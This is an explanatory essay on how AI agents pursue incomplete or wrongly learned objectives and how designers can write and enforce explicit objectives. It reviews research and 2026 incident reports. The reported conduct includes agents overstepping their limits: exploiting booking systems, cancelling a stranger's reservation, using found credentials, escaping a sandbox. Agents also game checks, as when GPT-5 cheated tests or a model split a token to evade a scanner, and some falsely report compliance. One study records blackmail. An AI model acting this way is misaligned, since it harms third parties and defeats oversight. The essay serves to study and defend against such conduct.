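Testing a score on ordinary cases may not reveal its flaws. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example with three possible outputs. Two are common, with acceptabilities of 0.9 and 0.6, and the score correctly ranks the first above the second. The third occurs only 2% of the time and has an acceptability of 0.4, but a flaw in the scoring gives it the highest score. An engineer who sampled a few outputs would probably conclude that the scoring was fine. Training that strongly optimises the score would then make the third output common.

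It is unclear how often real scores have heavy-tailed errors. Kwa and colleagues examined two reward models, which are programs trained on people's judgements to rate a language model's answers, and found their scores mostly consistent with light tails. This is mildly reassuring, but the models were small and rated short pieces of text. The tests also did not cover tampering, and an agent with a command line can tamper with the instrument that measures it. Kwa and colleagues also say that their assumption of independent errors probably fails in practice. It certainly fails for the server agent, which can raise its score by giving up something the company values.

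### Leaving something out of the objective

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models that kind of trade. In the model, people care about *L* attributes of the world, such as uptime and security, and always prefer more of each. The attributes compete for limited resources, and each has a lowest possible level. The agent maximizes a fixed objective that covers only *J* of the attributes, where *J* is smaller than *L*.

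They first prove that if the agent settles on a final state, every attribute missing from the objective ends up at its lowest possible level. If a missing attribute were above its minimum, the agent could lower it slightly and use the freed resources to raise an attribute that the objective includes, so the state would not be final.

According to the main theorem, an agent with an incomplete objective will eventually push overall value below any given level, however low, if an attribute missing from the objective can fall far enough. This holds for every incomplete objective exactly when, for every *u*, the set of states that are both possible and worth at least *u* is compact (closed and bounded). Roughly, changing the world too far in any direction must make it either impossible or undesirable.

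Suppose the company's overall value is uptime plus security, and its resources require uptime² + security² ≤ 100. The company starts with uptime at 5 and security at about 8.7. The agent's objective mentions only uptime:

| Uptime | Security | Overall value |
|---|---|---|
| 5.0 | 8.7 | 13.7 |
| 7.1 | 7.1 | 14.1 |
| 9.0 | 4.4 | 13.4 |
| 10.0 | 0.0 | 10.0 |

At first the agent improves the overall result, because raising uptime from 5 to 6 lowers security by only about 0.7 units, but raising it from 9 to 10 lowers security by about 4.4. On real servers, delaying an update until a quiet night avoids a restart at the busiest time and adds little risk. Skipping every update for a year avoids only a little more downtime and leaves the servers very vulnerable to attack.

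The company would struggle to notice the turning point from the dashboard, since uptime improves at every stage. A short trial would also look like a success, because it would end while the agent was still helping. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell find the same rise and fall in a content recommendation example whose objective includes advertising revenue and engagement quality but omits content diversity and community well-being.

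How much this should worry a designer depends on whether the theorem's assumptions fit the agent. The theorem assumes that the agent keeps optimizing, but one that clears a full disk and then stops may never come near the point where further optimization does harm. It also assumes that improving some attributes means sacrificing others, but replacing an unreliable old server may improve both uptime and security. Finally, the theorem gives no timescale, so the harm could take hours or decades to appear.

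Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that the bad result disappears if the agent doesn't change any attribute the objective leaves out, because any gain in the objective is then a real gain. They admit this is hard to arrange when nobody has a list of those attributes. People can also get steady improvements by revising the objective as conditions change, as long as the agent doesn't waste resources or change the world faster than they can react.

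Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, draw a harsher conclusion about objectives that judge an agent only by outcomes. In their example, which resembles the server agent, an agent maintains the software for an electricity grid and scores well by keeping outages low and passing regular simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, which happen when a sensor reading crosses a safety threshold, so the agent loosens the thresholds. It then changes the simulator so that its software keeps passing. Outages fall, but the grid is now at serious risk of a catastrophic blackout. An agent that acted at random would be much safer, because doing this much damage takes considerable skill.

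They also prove a lower limit on how much information about what people want the objective must contain for a highly capable agent to maximise it safely. The limit is *D*/*p*, where *D* grows as acceptable outcomes become rarer and *p* is the best chance a capable agent has of bringing about any one outcome. A small *p* raises the limit because most acceptable outcomes will be unattainable, so the objective has to identify many alternatives.

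The theorem doesn't establish how large this limit is in practice. Suppose maximising an arbitrary goal would score about 0.01 on a scale where the best outcome is 1, and anything below 0.5 counts as a catastrophe. *D* is then about 2.3 bits. If *p* is one in a million, the objective needs about 2.3 million bits, less than a typical phone photo. Marklund and colleagues think the real requirement is far greater, perhaps terabytes for each of millions or billions of outcomes, but nobody has measured it.

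The theorem also assumes that knowing the value of one outcome, or of one group of similar outcomes, reveals nothing about the value of the rest. Human preferences are more predictable than that, since someone who objects to one blackout will object to most others. Marklund and colleagues argue more convincingly that a designer can correct any particular failure once she has found it, but there are too many possible failures to list in advance.

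### When the expected route is closed

An agent that tries one method after another until something works can run into the same problem as one that compares a thousand plans at once. If all the ordinary methods fail, only unusual ones are left, and the person who set the task may find them unacceptable. Several incidents in 2026 followed this pattern.

In one case, an Australian man asked an AI assistant to get him into a fitness class that had sold out. According to Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy*, the agent used a weakness in the gym's booking system to reserve classes months further ahead than the rules allowed. When the man then asked it to move him up a waiting list, it cancelled a stranger's reservation. The agent did what he asked both times. The news agency Anadolu gives much the same account. Both reports are second-hand and neither quotes the man's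 exact instructions, so it is hard to know how much he encouraged the agent.

Mint reports that OpenAI disclosed a similar case in September. An internal model researching public statistics on an Australian government service had trouble finding the figures, then entered non-public parts of the service without permission. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had reached patient-level records, personal information or credentials. The evidence comes from OpenAI, which has the best records of what happened but also an obvious interest in how serious the incident looks.

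Independent researchers found the most thoroughly documented case. Between 28 September and 8 October, agents running on servers of the Chinese company Tencent tried to answer questions such as which entrance to Chengdu Zoo most people use. The answer was on Amap, Alibaba's map service, which blocks automated requests. The Indian Express' *China’s Tencent says AI agents showed unintended browsing behaviour* reports that the agents then tried to get the data through other websites and with access keys they had found in public code. The research group Swarmchasers recorded 2,818 attempts.

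Most of the attempts failed. TechRadar's *'Some agents exhibited unintended web-browsing behavior'* puts the total at more than 2,600 and reports that nearly half of the records in an earlier sample ended at an empty Amap page or a login prompt. Some agents did retrieve visitor figures, mostly from stored copies of pages, and one access key belonging to another company returned real data about places. Swarmchasers found no evidence that the agents had broken through Amap's main safeguards, and couldn't tell whether any agent had read the results or finished its task. Tencent confirmed that the agents came from its evaluations of other companies' models, and said it found no evidence of deliberate targeting or coordination.

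The researchers also exchanged messages with the agents while they were running. According to a Bloomberg columnist writing in Mint, the agents wrote that they were trying to answer users' questions as accurately as possible. This fits the other evidence, but a model's account of its own motives is weak evidence, because the model could have produced the same plausible explanation whatever had caused its behaviour.

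Agents that OpenAI was training and evaluating behaved similarly on American government websites. Outlook India's *In America, OpenAI's "Rogue" AI Agents Are Now Showing Up At Govt* describes one that used credentials it had found online to reach Census Bureau data, although the data were public. Another, which appears to have come from OpenAI, tried unsuccessfully to hack a Department of Education site. The research group Transluce, which examined the incidents, found that the agents were often working on ordinary research questions unrelated to cyber security, and escalated when normal methods failed.

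Researchers had already seen specification gaming in tests, where they usually call it reward hacking. In 2025 METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, reported that several leading models had raised their scores on its tasks by exploiting the scoring instead of doing the work. Turtayev, Fedorova and colleagues (2025) offered a public bounty for clear, reproducible cases of agents pursuing unintended goals. They received 295 submissions in about five weeks and rewarded nine. Some of the others may also have shown real misbehaviour, since a case also had to be convincing and easy to reproduce to earn a reward.

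More capable models still behave this way. In August 2026, OpenAI published a report on the agents that had broken into the software platform Hugging Face during the company's tests. According to Insurance Journal's *OpenAI Report Says Its Network Was Hacked by Its Own Rogue AI* (2026), OpenAI also found agents cheating on tasks unrelated to cyber security.

Counts of real incidents are hard to interpret. Mint reports that METR's database held 44 cases by May 2026 in which agents had clearly acted against their users' intent. According to Hindustan Times, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British research organisation, counted 11.3 reported loss-of-control incidents per day in the 30 days to 7 August. The two organisations must be counting very different things. Neither figure measures how often agents misbehave per task, and even if that rate stayed the same, reports would increase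 as more people use agents and more journalists look for such stories.

### The right objective, wrongly learned

A perfectly worded objective would not rule out misalignment, because an agent's training determines which goal it pursues. Langosco and colleagues, and separately Shah and colleagues, studied this failure in 2022 under the name goal misgeneralisation. In the best-known example, Langosco and colleagues trained a game-playing agent by rewarding it for reaching a coin, which was always at the far right of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent tended to ignore it and run to the right-hand end. The reward was correct, but reaching the coin and going right had earned the same reward in training, so the agent could do equally well by learning either goal.

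The server agent could go wrong in the same way. Suppose its developer trains it on simulated faults and rewards it only when customers can use the service again, which is what the company wants. In the simulation, the health check passes when the service works and fails when it doesn't, so the agent might learn to make the check pass. On the company's real servers, where a health check can point to an address that no longer exists, the agent might rewrite the check and stop there.

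The same behaviour could also come from a faulty objective, for instance if the developer had rewarded the agent for passing the check. An engineer can find the cause by scoring the bad outcome with the original objective. If the score is high, the objective was wrong, but if it is low, the agent learned the wrong goal and rewriting the objective may not help.

This test is harder to apply to a large language model. Its behaviour comes from several kinds of training as well as the instructions for the current task, and the company that deploys it usually doesn't know what the model's developer rewarded.

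An incident that OpenAI disclosed on 18 November 2026 may be an example of an agent acting on something it wrongly learned. According to KIberblick's *Agent baut nach Compaction heimliche Mail-Kopie* (2026), a German report on the disclosure, the agent was writing a document about health and fitness priorities. Partway through, the software replaced the agent's history with a summary, as Codex does on long runs. The summary was accurate and still described the fitness document, but the agent began looking for a script about vehicle costs that nobody had mentioned. When it couldn't find one, it assumed that a colleague had set up the environment again. It then wrote scripts that would secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised address.

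The agent never ran the scripts and no email went out. The incident happened on 17 October during a training run with an internal research model, and OpenAI's automatic monitoring caught it.

This doesn't look like specification gaming, because copying email wouldn't improve a fitness document. Hindustan Times quotes OpenAI as saying that the behaviour might come from training the model to resist prompt injections (malicious instructions hidden in material that an agent reads), though OpenAI is uncertain. If that explanation is right, training meant to make the model safer had a harmful side effect in an unrelated task. That would resemble goal misgeneralisation, although a single episode can't show that the model had a lasting goal.

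KIberblick points to the summary as the apparent trigger. Both explanations could be true, since losing its history may have confused the agent and its training may have influenced what it did next. OpenAI could test its explanation by giving the same summary many times to versions of the model with and without the prompt-injection training. If only the trained version wrote such scripts, that would be good evidence for OpenAI's explanation.

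### "Rogue" agents or badly specified tasks

News reports often call these agents "rogue", but experts disagree about whether the word fits. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, told Anadolu that such incidents illustrate an alignment problem, in which the AI achieves its objective in a way its operator didn't intend. But he warned against treating every incident as evidence of rogue AI, by which he means systems that rapidly become more intelligent until people can no longer control them. He also suspects that AI companies exaggerate what their systems can do, because publicity attracts investment and may influence regulation in their favour.

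Bruce Schneier, a security expert who lectures at Harvard, told Anadolu there are now too many incidents to dismiss as publicity stunts. The UK AI Security Institute, which sells no models, has seen similar behaviour in its own tests. Schneier compares the agents to a genie that grants exactly what someone asks for, with results they didn't want, and calls the gym booking "a perfect example". He doesn't think the agents are malicious.

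Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, is more alarmed. Hindustan Times reports him saying that "significant loss of control events" are already happening in computer systems and could easily happen in financial markets. He asks how people can keep power forever over entities far more powerful than themselves. Yet he explains the Hugging Face incident in fairly mundane terms, saying that OpenAI asked the agents to do well in an exam, so they went to steal information that would help.

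The three largely agree about what the agents did and why, and differ mainly about what the incidents imply for the future. Thickstun sees little sign of runaway systems so far, while Russell expects the same single-mindedness to become far more dangerous as agents gain power. The incidents can't settle this, because they don't show whether agents will become better at respecting limits as quickly as at getting round them.

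There is decent evidence that badly designed tasks contribute. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic admit rogue AI agents did more than first thought* says that, in their reports, the two companies partly blame tasks that were too difficult or even impossible. TechRadar similarly objects to Tencent's description of the zoo searches as "unintended". If only Amap displays the answer and Amap blocks automated requests, the evaluation included a question that the agents could hardly answer by legitimate means.

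That explains why the agents looked for another route, but not why they considered these routes acceptable. A person who wants a place in a gym class doesn't usually add that the assistant must not cancel a stranger's booking, and a human assistant wouldn't need to be told. If leaving this out makes a task badly specified, then nearly all the tasks people give each other are badly specified. An agent can also answer an impossible question honestly by reporting that it couldn't find the answer.

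Rowan Howard-Jones, one of the Swarmchasers researchers, uses "rogue" more loosely, for an agent that acts outside the bounds of its task. She told the Bloomberg columnist that if she asks an agent to check her bank balance but forgets to supply her login details, it should not hack into the bank. Her definition doesn't depend on what the agent wants, so it covers the gym, government statistics and zoo cases. The columnist still worries that attributing human motives to AI takes responsibility away from the people who build and deploy it. Blaming a badly specified task can also shift responsibility away from them and onto users with ordinary requests, such as the one who wanted to go to Pilates.

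Making agents less persistent would prevent some of these incidents, but persistence also helps make them useful. Axios contrasts the gym booking with a major advance that Claude made on a 167-year-old mathematical problem, after 650 failed ideas and encouragement from its supervisor to keep going. An agent should carry on after a failed proof because nobody put the difficulty there on purpose, whereas someone chose the booking limit to keep the classes fair. The agent may treat both as just another failed attempt unless its training or instructions help it tell them apart.

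## Writing an explicit objective and checking that it holds

A designer can tell the agent in advance which obstacles it may work around and which it must respect. "Minimise downtime" doesn't specify this, or when the agent has done enough, how much it may spend or who has to agree to a risky repair. An explicit objective settles these points in writing by specifying the target state (how things should be), a test for completion, the constraints and their priority, prohibited actions, available resources, the agent's authority, and what the agent should do if it cannot complete the task as intended.

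### Rewriting "minimise downtime"

The table shows a better objective for the server agent, built one part at a time. Each row adds a part that rules out the bad plan the row above still allowed.

| Part | What the company writes | Bad plan it excludes | Bad plan still open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target state | Customers can place orders for at least 99.9% of each month. | Taking big risks to remove the last seconds of downtime | Leaving servers in maintenance mode, so that the dashboard records no downtime |
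| Test for completion | A program outside your reach places a test order every minute. Each failure counts as a minute of downtime. | Leaving servers in maintenance mode | Turning off security updates |
| Constraints and priority | Install every security update within seven days, even if that means missing the target. | Turning off security updates | Deleting old customer records to free disk space |
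| Prohibited actions | Never delete customer data or backups. | Deleting old customer records | Renting fifty spare servers |
| Resources | Rent at most two extra servers. | Renting fifty spare servers | Restarting a database that another team runs |
| Authority | You may change the web servers. Only the database team may approve changes to the database. | Restarting the database without asking | Using an emergency override while the database team is asleep |
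| If you cannot do the task | Leave the servers in their last working state, stop, and tell the engineer on call which rule is in the way. | Using the emergency override | Emptying a server before an update, so that the cost-saving program switches it off |

An uptime target of 99.9% allows about 43 minutes of downtime in a 30-day month, so the agent has little to gain from a risky repair while downtime is within that limit.

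The company also has to rank its rules. Suppose a security update is due tonight and needs a database restart, but nobody on the database team is answering. The seven-day rule favours the restart, but the authority rule forbids it. If the company hasn't decided which rule takes priority, the agent will decide.

Some of the bad plans that seem to be excluded are still possible. An agent that can recognise the test orders could serve them first and leave real customers waiting. The last bad plan is also still possible, because nobody at the company remembers the cost-saving program.

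Lists of prohibitions stay incomplete partly because they usually name actions, while people care about results, and most results can come about in many ways. An agent that may not delete customer records could overwrite them, or shorten the period for which another program keeps them. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that a model was trying to recover other systems' private solutions to a problem when a scanner detected an authentication token, which works like a password, and blocked the model. The model split the token in two, disguised the pieces and reassembled them when the program ran. It wrote that it was doing this to get round the scanner.

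A designer can instead list what the agent may do and block everything else. Forgetting an entry is then a less serious mistake, because it usually only stops the agent from making a useful repair. But allow lists go out of date too, and the Australian Signals Directorate warns that an outdated one can leave an agent with more access than intended. An allow list also can't prevent harm from a combination of permitted actions that are each harmless alone.

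### Conditions the agent must preserve

Another approach is to prohibit certain results. *The First Law of Robotics* (Weld and Etzioni, 1994) describes how a planning program could do this. In one example, which closely resembles the server agent's work, someone tells a software agent to bring disk use below 90%, and it succeeds by deleting irreplaceable files that nobody had backed up.

Weld and Etzioni define two kinds of condition. Under *dont-disturb*, anything that satisfies the condition at the start must still satisfy it after every step. Under *restore*, the agent may break the condition along the way but must make it hold again by the end. For example, it may unpack a compressed file to search it as long as it compresses the file again. *Dont-disturb* takes priority over the user's goal, so the agent must refuse an order that it can carry out only by breaking such a condition. The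 goal takes priority over *restore*, because they think a direct order should outweigh a general wish for tidiness.

Before adding an action to its plan, the planner compares the action's effects with every *dont-disturb* condition. If it finds a conflict, it has four possible repairs:

- It can disavow the harm if the harmful state already existed at the start.
- It can confront the threat if the action does harm only in certain circumstances, by adding a step that rules those circumstances out.
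- It can evade the conflict by satisfying the condition in another way.
- It can refuse the action and look for another plan.

Suppose the agent must never delete a file without a backup, and the planner considers deleting a file that has none. The file exists and the command always deletes it, so the planner can't disavow or confront the harm. It must either back up the file first or leave it alone.

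*Dont-disturb* conditions don't require the agent to fix problems that existed before it started. If strangers can already read someone else's file, the agent may leave it that way. An agent that does nothing therefore satisfies all of these conditions, so they never contradict each other.

This check covers routes the designer never thought of but, like other plan checks, it relies on an accurate description of the world. Weld and Etzioni assume that only the agent changes the world, which isn't true at the server company. Somebody also has to choose the conditions, and a planner with no condition about security updates would turn those updates off without finding any conflict.

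### Penalties for side effects

Side-effect penalties try to protect things that nobody has named, by charging the agent for large changes of any kind. In *Penalizing Side Effects Using Stepwise Relative Reachability* (2018), Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues charge it for closing off options. Their penalty is an average over every possible state *s* of the world:

penalty = average over *s* of max(*R*(*b*, *s*) − *R*(*x*, *s*), 0)

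Here *x* is the current state and *b* is the baseline state it is compared with, such as the one the world would be in if the agent had done nothing. *R*(*x*, *s*) measures how easily the agent can get from *x* to *s*. It equals *γᴺ*, where *N* is the smallest number of steps needed and *γ* is a number a little below 1. *R* is therefore 1 for the state the agent is already in and 0 for a state it can never reach. Taking the maximum with zero counts only losses, so making one state easier to reach doesn't offset making another harder to reach. The agent's total score is its task score minus *β* times the penalty, where *β* sets how much side effects matter.

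Suppose the world contains only the server agent's debugging file, which can be intact, compressed or deleted, and *γ* is 0.9. The agent can compress, unpack or delete the file in one step, but it can't recover a deleted file. The baseline is the intact file.

| State the agent might want later | Reachability if it does nothing | After compressing | After deleting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 1 | 0.9 | 0 |
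| Compressed | 0.9 | 1 | 0 |
| Deleted | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1 |
| **Penalty** | 0 | 0.03 | 0.63 |

Deleting the file frees more space, so suppose it earns 6 points and compressing it earns 5. Without a penalty, the agent deletes the file. With *β* at 10, compressing is worth about 4.7 points and deleting about −0.3, so the agent compresses it. If *β* is below about 1.7, the agent still deletes it. The formula doesn't determine which value a designer should use, and a very high one makes the agent too cautious to do anything.

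The choice of baseline causes more trouble. If the baseline is the state of the environment when the agent started, the penalty also counts changes that other people make. An engineer who deletes an old test account raises the agent's penalty, so the agent has an incentive to stop her.

Comparing the world with one in which the agent never acted removes that incentive but can create an incentive for the agent to undo its own work. Without the agent, the full disk would have crashed the server. Once the agent has saved the server and collected the points, it can lower its penalty slightly by letting the server crash. Krakovna and colleagues illustrate the problem with an agent that earns a reward for taking a vase off a conveyor belt, then puts the vase back so that it breaks.

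Their solution is to compare each action with doing nothing at that moment. The rescued server is then part of the baseline, so the agent gains nothing by crashing it. But the baseline also includes any damage the agent has already done. One step after the agent moves customers off a server, the empty server counts as normal, and the penalty gives the agent no reason to bring the customers back.

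Attainable utility preservation, which Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli proposed in 2020, replaces the list of states with a set of other goals, which can even be random. It penalizes the agent for any action that raises or lowers its ability to pursue those goals. It would therefore penalize an agent for giving itself administrator rights, which the reachability penalty would allow. In small grid games, their agent avoided several side effects that nobody had described to it.

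Neither penalty would reliably keep the security updates on. The agent can turn them back on in one step, so turning them off removes almost no options until an intruder breaks in, and the penalty accounts for the break-in only if the agent can predict it. Both methods also require the agent to work out what it could still achieve from each state, which is feasible in a grid game but not for a whole company's computers. A designer can still apply the idea of preserving options by having the agent back up files before compressing or deleting them, and compress them before it considers deleting them.

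### Leaving the agent unsure of the objective

Stuart Russell argues in *Human Compatible* (2019) that giving a machine a fixed objective is a mistake. He reasons that a machine which is certain of its objective has no reason to accept correction, because being switched off would prevent it from achieving that objective. He proposes building machines that try to satisfy people's preferences while remaining unsure what those preferences are.

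Inverse reward design, by Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), applies this idea to a written objective. The agent treats the objective as evidence of what the designer wants. It assumes she wrote an objective that would produce good behaviour in the situations she had in mind, and works out which intended objectives would have led her to write it.

Suppose the designer wrote "minimise downtime" with last year's faults in mind, and the updates stayed on during all of them. She may care only about downtime, or about security as well. She would have written the same words either way, so an agent that considered the two equally likely before reading them should still do so afterwards. Turning off updates might save two hours of downtime in the first case and do damage equivalent to 50 hours of downtime in the second. Turning them off therefore loses 24 hours on average, so the agent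 leaves them on.

This works only if the agent considers that the designer might care about security. It can also make the agent overly cautious, because every new situation is by definition one the designer didn't have in mind.

Assistance games, which Hadfield-Menell, Russell and colleagues formalised in 2016, extend the idea to continuing work with a person. The person and the agent are both scored on how well things go for the person, but only the person knows what counts as going well. The agent learns this from the person's choices, corrections and answers, so asking a question can improve its score.

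A related model, the off-switch game, shows when an uncertain agent should defer to someone. Suppose the agent thinks a repair has an 80% chance of saving three hours and a 20% chance of losing ten. Going ahead saves 0.8 × 3 − 0.2 × 10 = 0.4 hours on average. If the agent first asks an engineer who always recognises a bad repair, it saves three hours in the good case and loses nothing in the bad one, an average saving of 2.4 hours. Asking is still better if the wait takes an hour. But if the agent is 99% sure the repair is good, going ahead saves 2.87 hours on average, while asking saves only 1.97 after the wait.

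So the agent defers only while it is unsure, and critics have focused on this. Ryan Carey pointed out in 2018 that if the agent's initial assumptions exclude what people actually want, it can become confident in the wrong answer and ignore an attempt to stop it. Eliezer Yudkowsky has objected that once an agent has learned everything it can from people, it has no further reason to defer to them. The usual reply is that an agent that really knows what people want doesn't need correction, and that designers should start it with assumptions broad enough to include the truth. This is reasonable in theory, but a designer who leaves things out of an objective could easily leave them out of the assumptions too.

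People also make mistakes, so their behaviour is an imperfect guide to what they want. Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) proved that behaviour alone can't separate a person's preferences from her errors, and that favouring simple explanations doesn't solve the problem. An engineer who postpones an update every week may dislike restarts, or she may keep forgetting. Designers can add assumptions, for example that someone who reverses a change within a minute didn't want it, but then they are again writing down what people want and may get it wrong.

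Today's language model agents don't usually calculate any of this. A designer can imitate the calculation by writing in the agent's instructions that the objective is incomplete and that the agent should ask before relying on anything the objective leaves out. Experiments can show whether agents follow such instructions.

### How much the wording matters

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) gave agents coding tasks that they could pass only by cheating. The researchers changed the automatic tests in ordinary tasks to contradict the written description. For example, a correct program might return 2 where the changed test required 3. The instructions gave the description priority over the tests and told the agents not to modify the tests, so every pass meant that an agent had broken the rules.

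On tasks based on real bug reports, OpenAI's GPT-5 cheated 76% of the time when one expected value in the tests was wrong and 54% of the time when the tests contradicted each other. It sometimes cheated without breaking the ban on editing tests. In one case, it created a kind of value that counted as equal to any text, which defeated the ban's purpose by letting two incompatible checks both pass.

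On a set of shorter programming problems, the prompt's wording greatly affected how often models cheated. Zhong and colleagues tried four prompts, all with the same ban in capital letters. Under the two loosest, OpenAI's GPT-5 and o3 cheated more than 85% of the time. The strictest told them to stop and explain if they found a faulty test, and not to shape their code to pass it. Under that prompt, GPT-5's rate fell to 1% and o3's to 33%. The loosest prompt also asked the models to "pass all tests", so some of the cheating could count as obedience, but the rate stayed above 85% under the next prompt, which left those words out.

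Strict wording helped much less on the bug reports. GPT-5 cheated 66% of the time with a looser prompt and 54% with a strict one, while Claude Opus 4.1 went from 55% to 50%. Letting agents end the run by flagging the task for a person worked better, at least for OpenAI's models. GPT-5's rate dropped from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, but Claude Opus 4.1 improved much less. This is good evidence for the last row of the server agent's objective, because an agent that has a legitimate way to stop has less reason to cheat.

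In Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Lynch, Wright and colleagues tested prohibitions on models that controlled a fictional company's email. In one scenario, the model learned that an executive planned to shut it down and that he was having an affair, information it could use for blackmail. When the researchers added explicit instructions not to endanger people or use anyone's personal affairs as leverage, harmful behaviour became less common but didn't stop. This shows that a model can break a rule that covers its exact situation. But the scenario left the models few other ways to protect themselves, so the result is weak evidence of how often agents would blackmail anyone in ordinary work.

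Business targets can also lead agents to break rules. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) reports violation rates from 0.0% to 62.8% across 12 models under pressure to meet performance targets, with most at 25% or more. Some models later judged their own actions to be unethical, so ignorance of the rules can't fully explain the violations.

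### Results for 2026 models

Newer models can follow rules very reliably when the work is routine. *Low Reasoning Effort Is Enough for Routine Office Work by Language-Model Agents* (2026) reports 840 runs of two versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.6, and neither version used a forbidden tool. The runs fell into groups of 84 or 56, and even with no violations in a group of 84, the true rate could still be as high as 3.5%. That rate may be acceptable for an agent that files documents, but not for one that can delete databases.

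The results are worse when an agent can finish only by breaking a rule. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) built 97 such scenarios in imaginary workplaces for *Unfinished-Bench*. In one, a payment needs two signatures but has only one. Nobody was available to approve anything, so the agent had to either leave the task unfinished or break the rule. They tested 12 open models (ones anyone can download), including several from 2026, in 13,968 runs.

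The models broke the rule in 4.7% of runs when the user stated it in the instructions, but in 32.2% when it appeared only in an internal document that the task pointed to. Every model did worse with the document. In further runs that pushed the agents to finish, 98.3% of the document violations happened after the rule had appeared on the agent's screen, so missing the rule doesn't explain the difference. In a sample of these violations, the agent had usually written the rule down in its reasoning before breaking it.

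The models may have learned this preference because developers train them to trust the user over documents, which might contain malicious instructions. The server company should therefore copy the important rules from its staff handbook into the agent's instructions.

Agents broke more rules when they were pressed to finish. Lee and colleagues told the agents not to stop until they were done and sent them back to work up to six times if they stopped early. Violations rose to 8.5% for rules from the user and 43.6% for rules in documents. Half of the extra violations came before the first reminder, so the opening instruction alone can increase violations. In one run, an agent correctly stopped because a research grant lacked a signature. After the second reminder, it paid the grant through a procedure that it had just noted was only for payments a bank had returned. When the rule came from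 the user, the same model made no payment even after six reminders.

Individual models varied widely around the average. Under added pressure to finish, GLM 5.3 broke document rules in 1.0% of runs and gpt-oss-120b in 89.7%, so the choice of model can matter more than the wording. The main test included no closed commercial models, but *Don't Leave the Task Unfinished* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) included one in a smaller experiment with three tasks. Its violation rate was 0% without the added pressure and 27.1% with it.

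That experiment also tested whether a user's behaviour could reduce violations. In the three open models, the violation rate was 68.8% under pressure to finish with no user present. It was similar (65.3%) when a user kept expressing trust, but fell to 41.7% when a user asked the agent to justify each step before continuing. Asking the agent to keep written notes of its actions and reasons also helped, though one model kept the notes in every run and broke the rules as often as without them. The users were scripted, and a real engineer would probably tire of asking for a justification at every step.

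### Instructions over long runs

An agent may follow an instruction at first and later stop. In *Technical Report*, Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) measured this "goal drift" by having models manage a simulated share portfolio. They instructed each model to pursue one goal, such as maximising profit, then showed it invented emails and news that favoured another, such as cutting emissions. The drift score is the fall in the share of the budget that an agent spends on its assigned goal, compared with a run without this pressure. If the share is 80% without pressure and 60% with it, the score is 0.2.

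Four models from 2024 scored between 0.51 and 0.93 when given a plain statement of the profit goal. Telling them that profit was their "one and only goal" and that they should ignore emissions reduced drift considerably in every model. But firm wording wasn't enough to prevent drift when an agent had to pursue a temporary goal before returning to its main one. Drift increased with the length of the temporary phase. Filler text of the same length had much less effect, which Arike and colleagues call only suggestive evidence that agents tend to repeat the pattern of their earlier actions.

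Newer models drift less, at least in this test. *Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) found almost no drift over 30 steps under the same pressure. However, several newer models continued in the wrong direction when they took over from an older model that had already drifted. Only GPT-5.1 consistently avoided this. Clearer wording helped GPT-5 mini, which recovered fully only once the prompt explained that its budget included the shares it already held.

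Drift also depends on the content of the instruction. In *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026) told coding agents to favour speed over security, while comments in the code contained arguments for security. GPT-5 mini complied at first, but by the ninth of 12 tasks it was breaking the instruction in every run. Checking only the first task would have missed this. The model showed little drift when it was told to favour security and the comments contained arguments for speed. Many people would agree with its preference for security, but an attacker could write such comments too.

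OpenAI's July report describes an agent that broke an instruction outside such a designed experiment. During an internal evaluation, the company told a model built for very long tasks to post its results only to Slack, an internal chat service. The instructions for the public benchmark it was working on were to post results on GitHub, a code-sharing site, and the model followed those instead. It was running in a sandbox, a sealed environment meant to keep it off the internet. Earlier models had given up at that point, but this one spent an hour finding a weakness in the sandbox and then published its results.

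Here the model put a document above its user, the reverse of what Lee and colleagues found. In both cases, though, the agent favoured whichever instruction required it to do more. Stating that the user's instructions take priority might have helped, but the word "only" was already fairly clear, and the sandbox was an obvious barrier.

OpenAI also found that its models retained instructions less well on long runs, and that training them to retain instructions kept them aligned for longer. It paused internal use of the model and added a monitor that follows the whole run and can stop it. When OpenAI replayed situations in which the model had misbehaved, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, though it gives no rates. It judged the missed actions to be minor. Agents in a separate OpenAI evaluation attacked Hugging Face the same month.

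### Enforcing the objective outside the model

Developers can move some rules from the prompt into code. *Concordat* (2026) compared the two approaches in customer-service agents that had to get an explicit yes before changing anything. With cooperative customers, the agents always followed the written rule. Under pressure, an agent using Anthropic's Haiku model broke it in 29 of 128 runs, and one using GPT-4.1 broke it in 13 of 50. When code withheld the tools for making changes until the customer had agreed, neither model made any unconfirmed changes. With GPT-4.1, the agent completed 22 tasks with the restriction and 20 without it. That difference is too small to mean much, but it suggests that the restriction did little to hinder task completion.

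Access limits worked in *ImpossibleBench* as well. Hiding the tests cut cheating to almost nothing, but agents also solved fewer legitimate problems. Making the tests read-only restored performance on those problems but blocked only editing, so agents could still write code that recognised a particular test and returned the expected answer.

The company also needs to check whether the agent kept to its objective without relying on the agent's own report. In 12 of 20 violations sampled from *Unfinished-Bench*, Gemma 4 26B falsely reported that it had followed the rules. Another model recorded an approval that a finance chief had never given, then presented it as fact.

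Checking only the final result would also miss violations. In one set of *Concordat* runs, the agent made unconfirmed changes in 13 tasks and still received full marks in eight of them, because the database ended up correct. The server company therefore needs both the test orders and a log of the agent's actions that the agent can't edit. A second model can help read such logs, but the models Zhong and colleagues tried caught only 42% to 65% of the cheating in the more complicated tasks.

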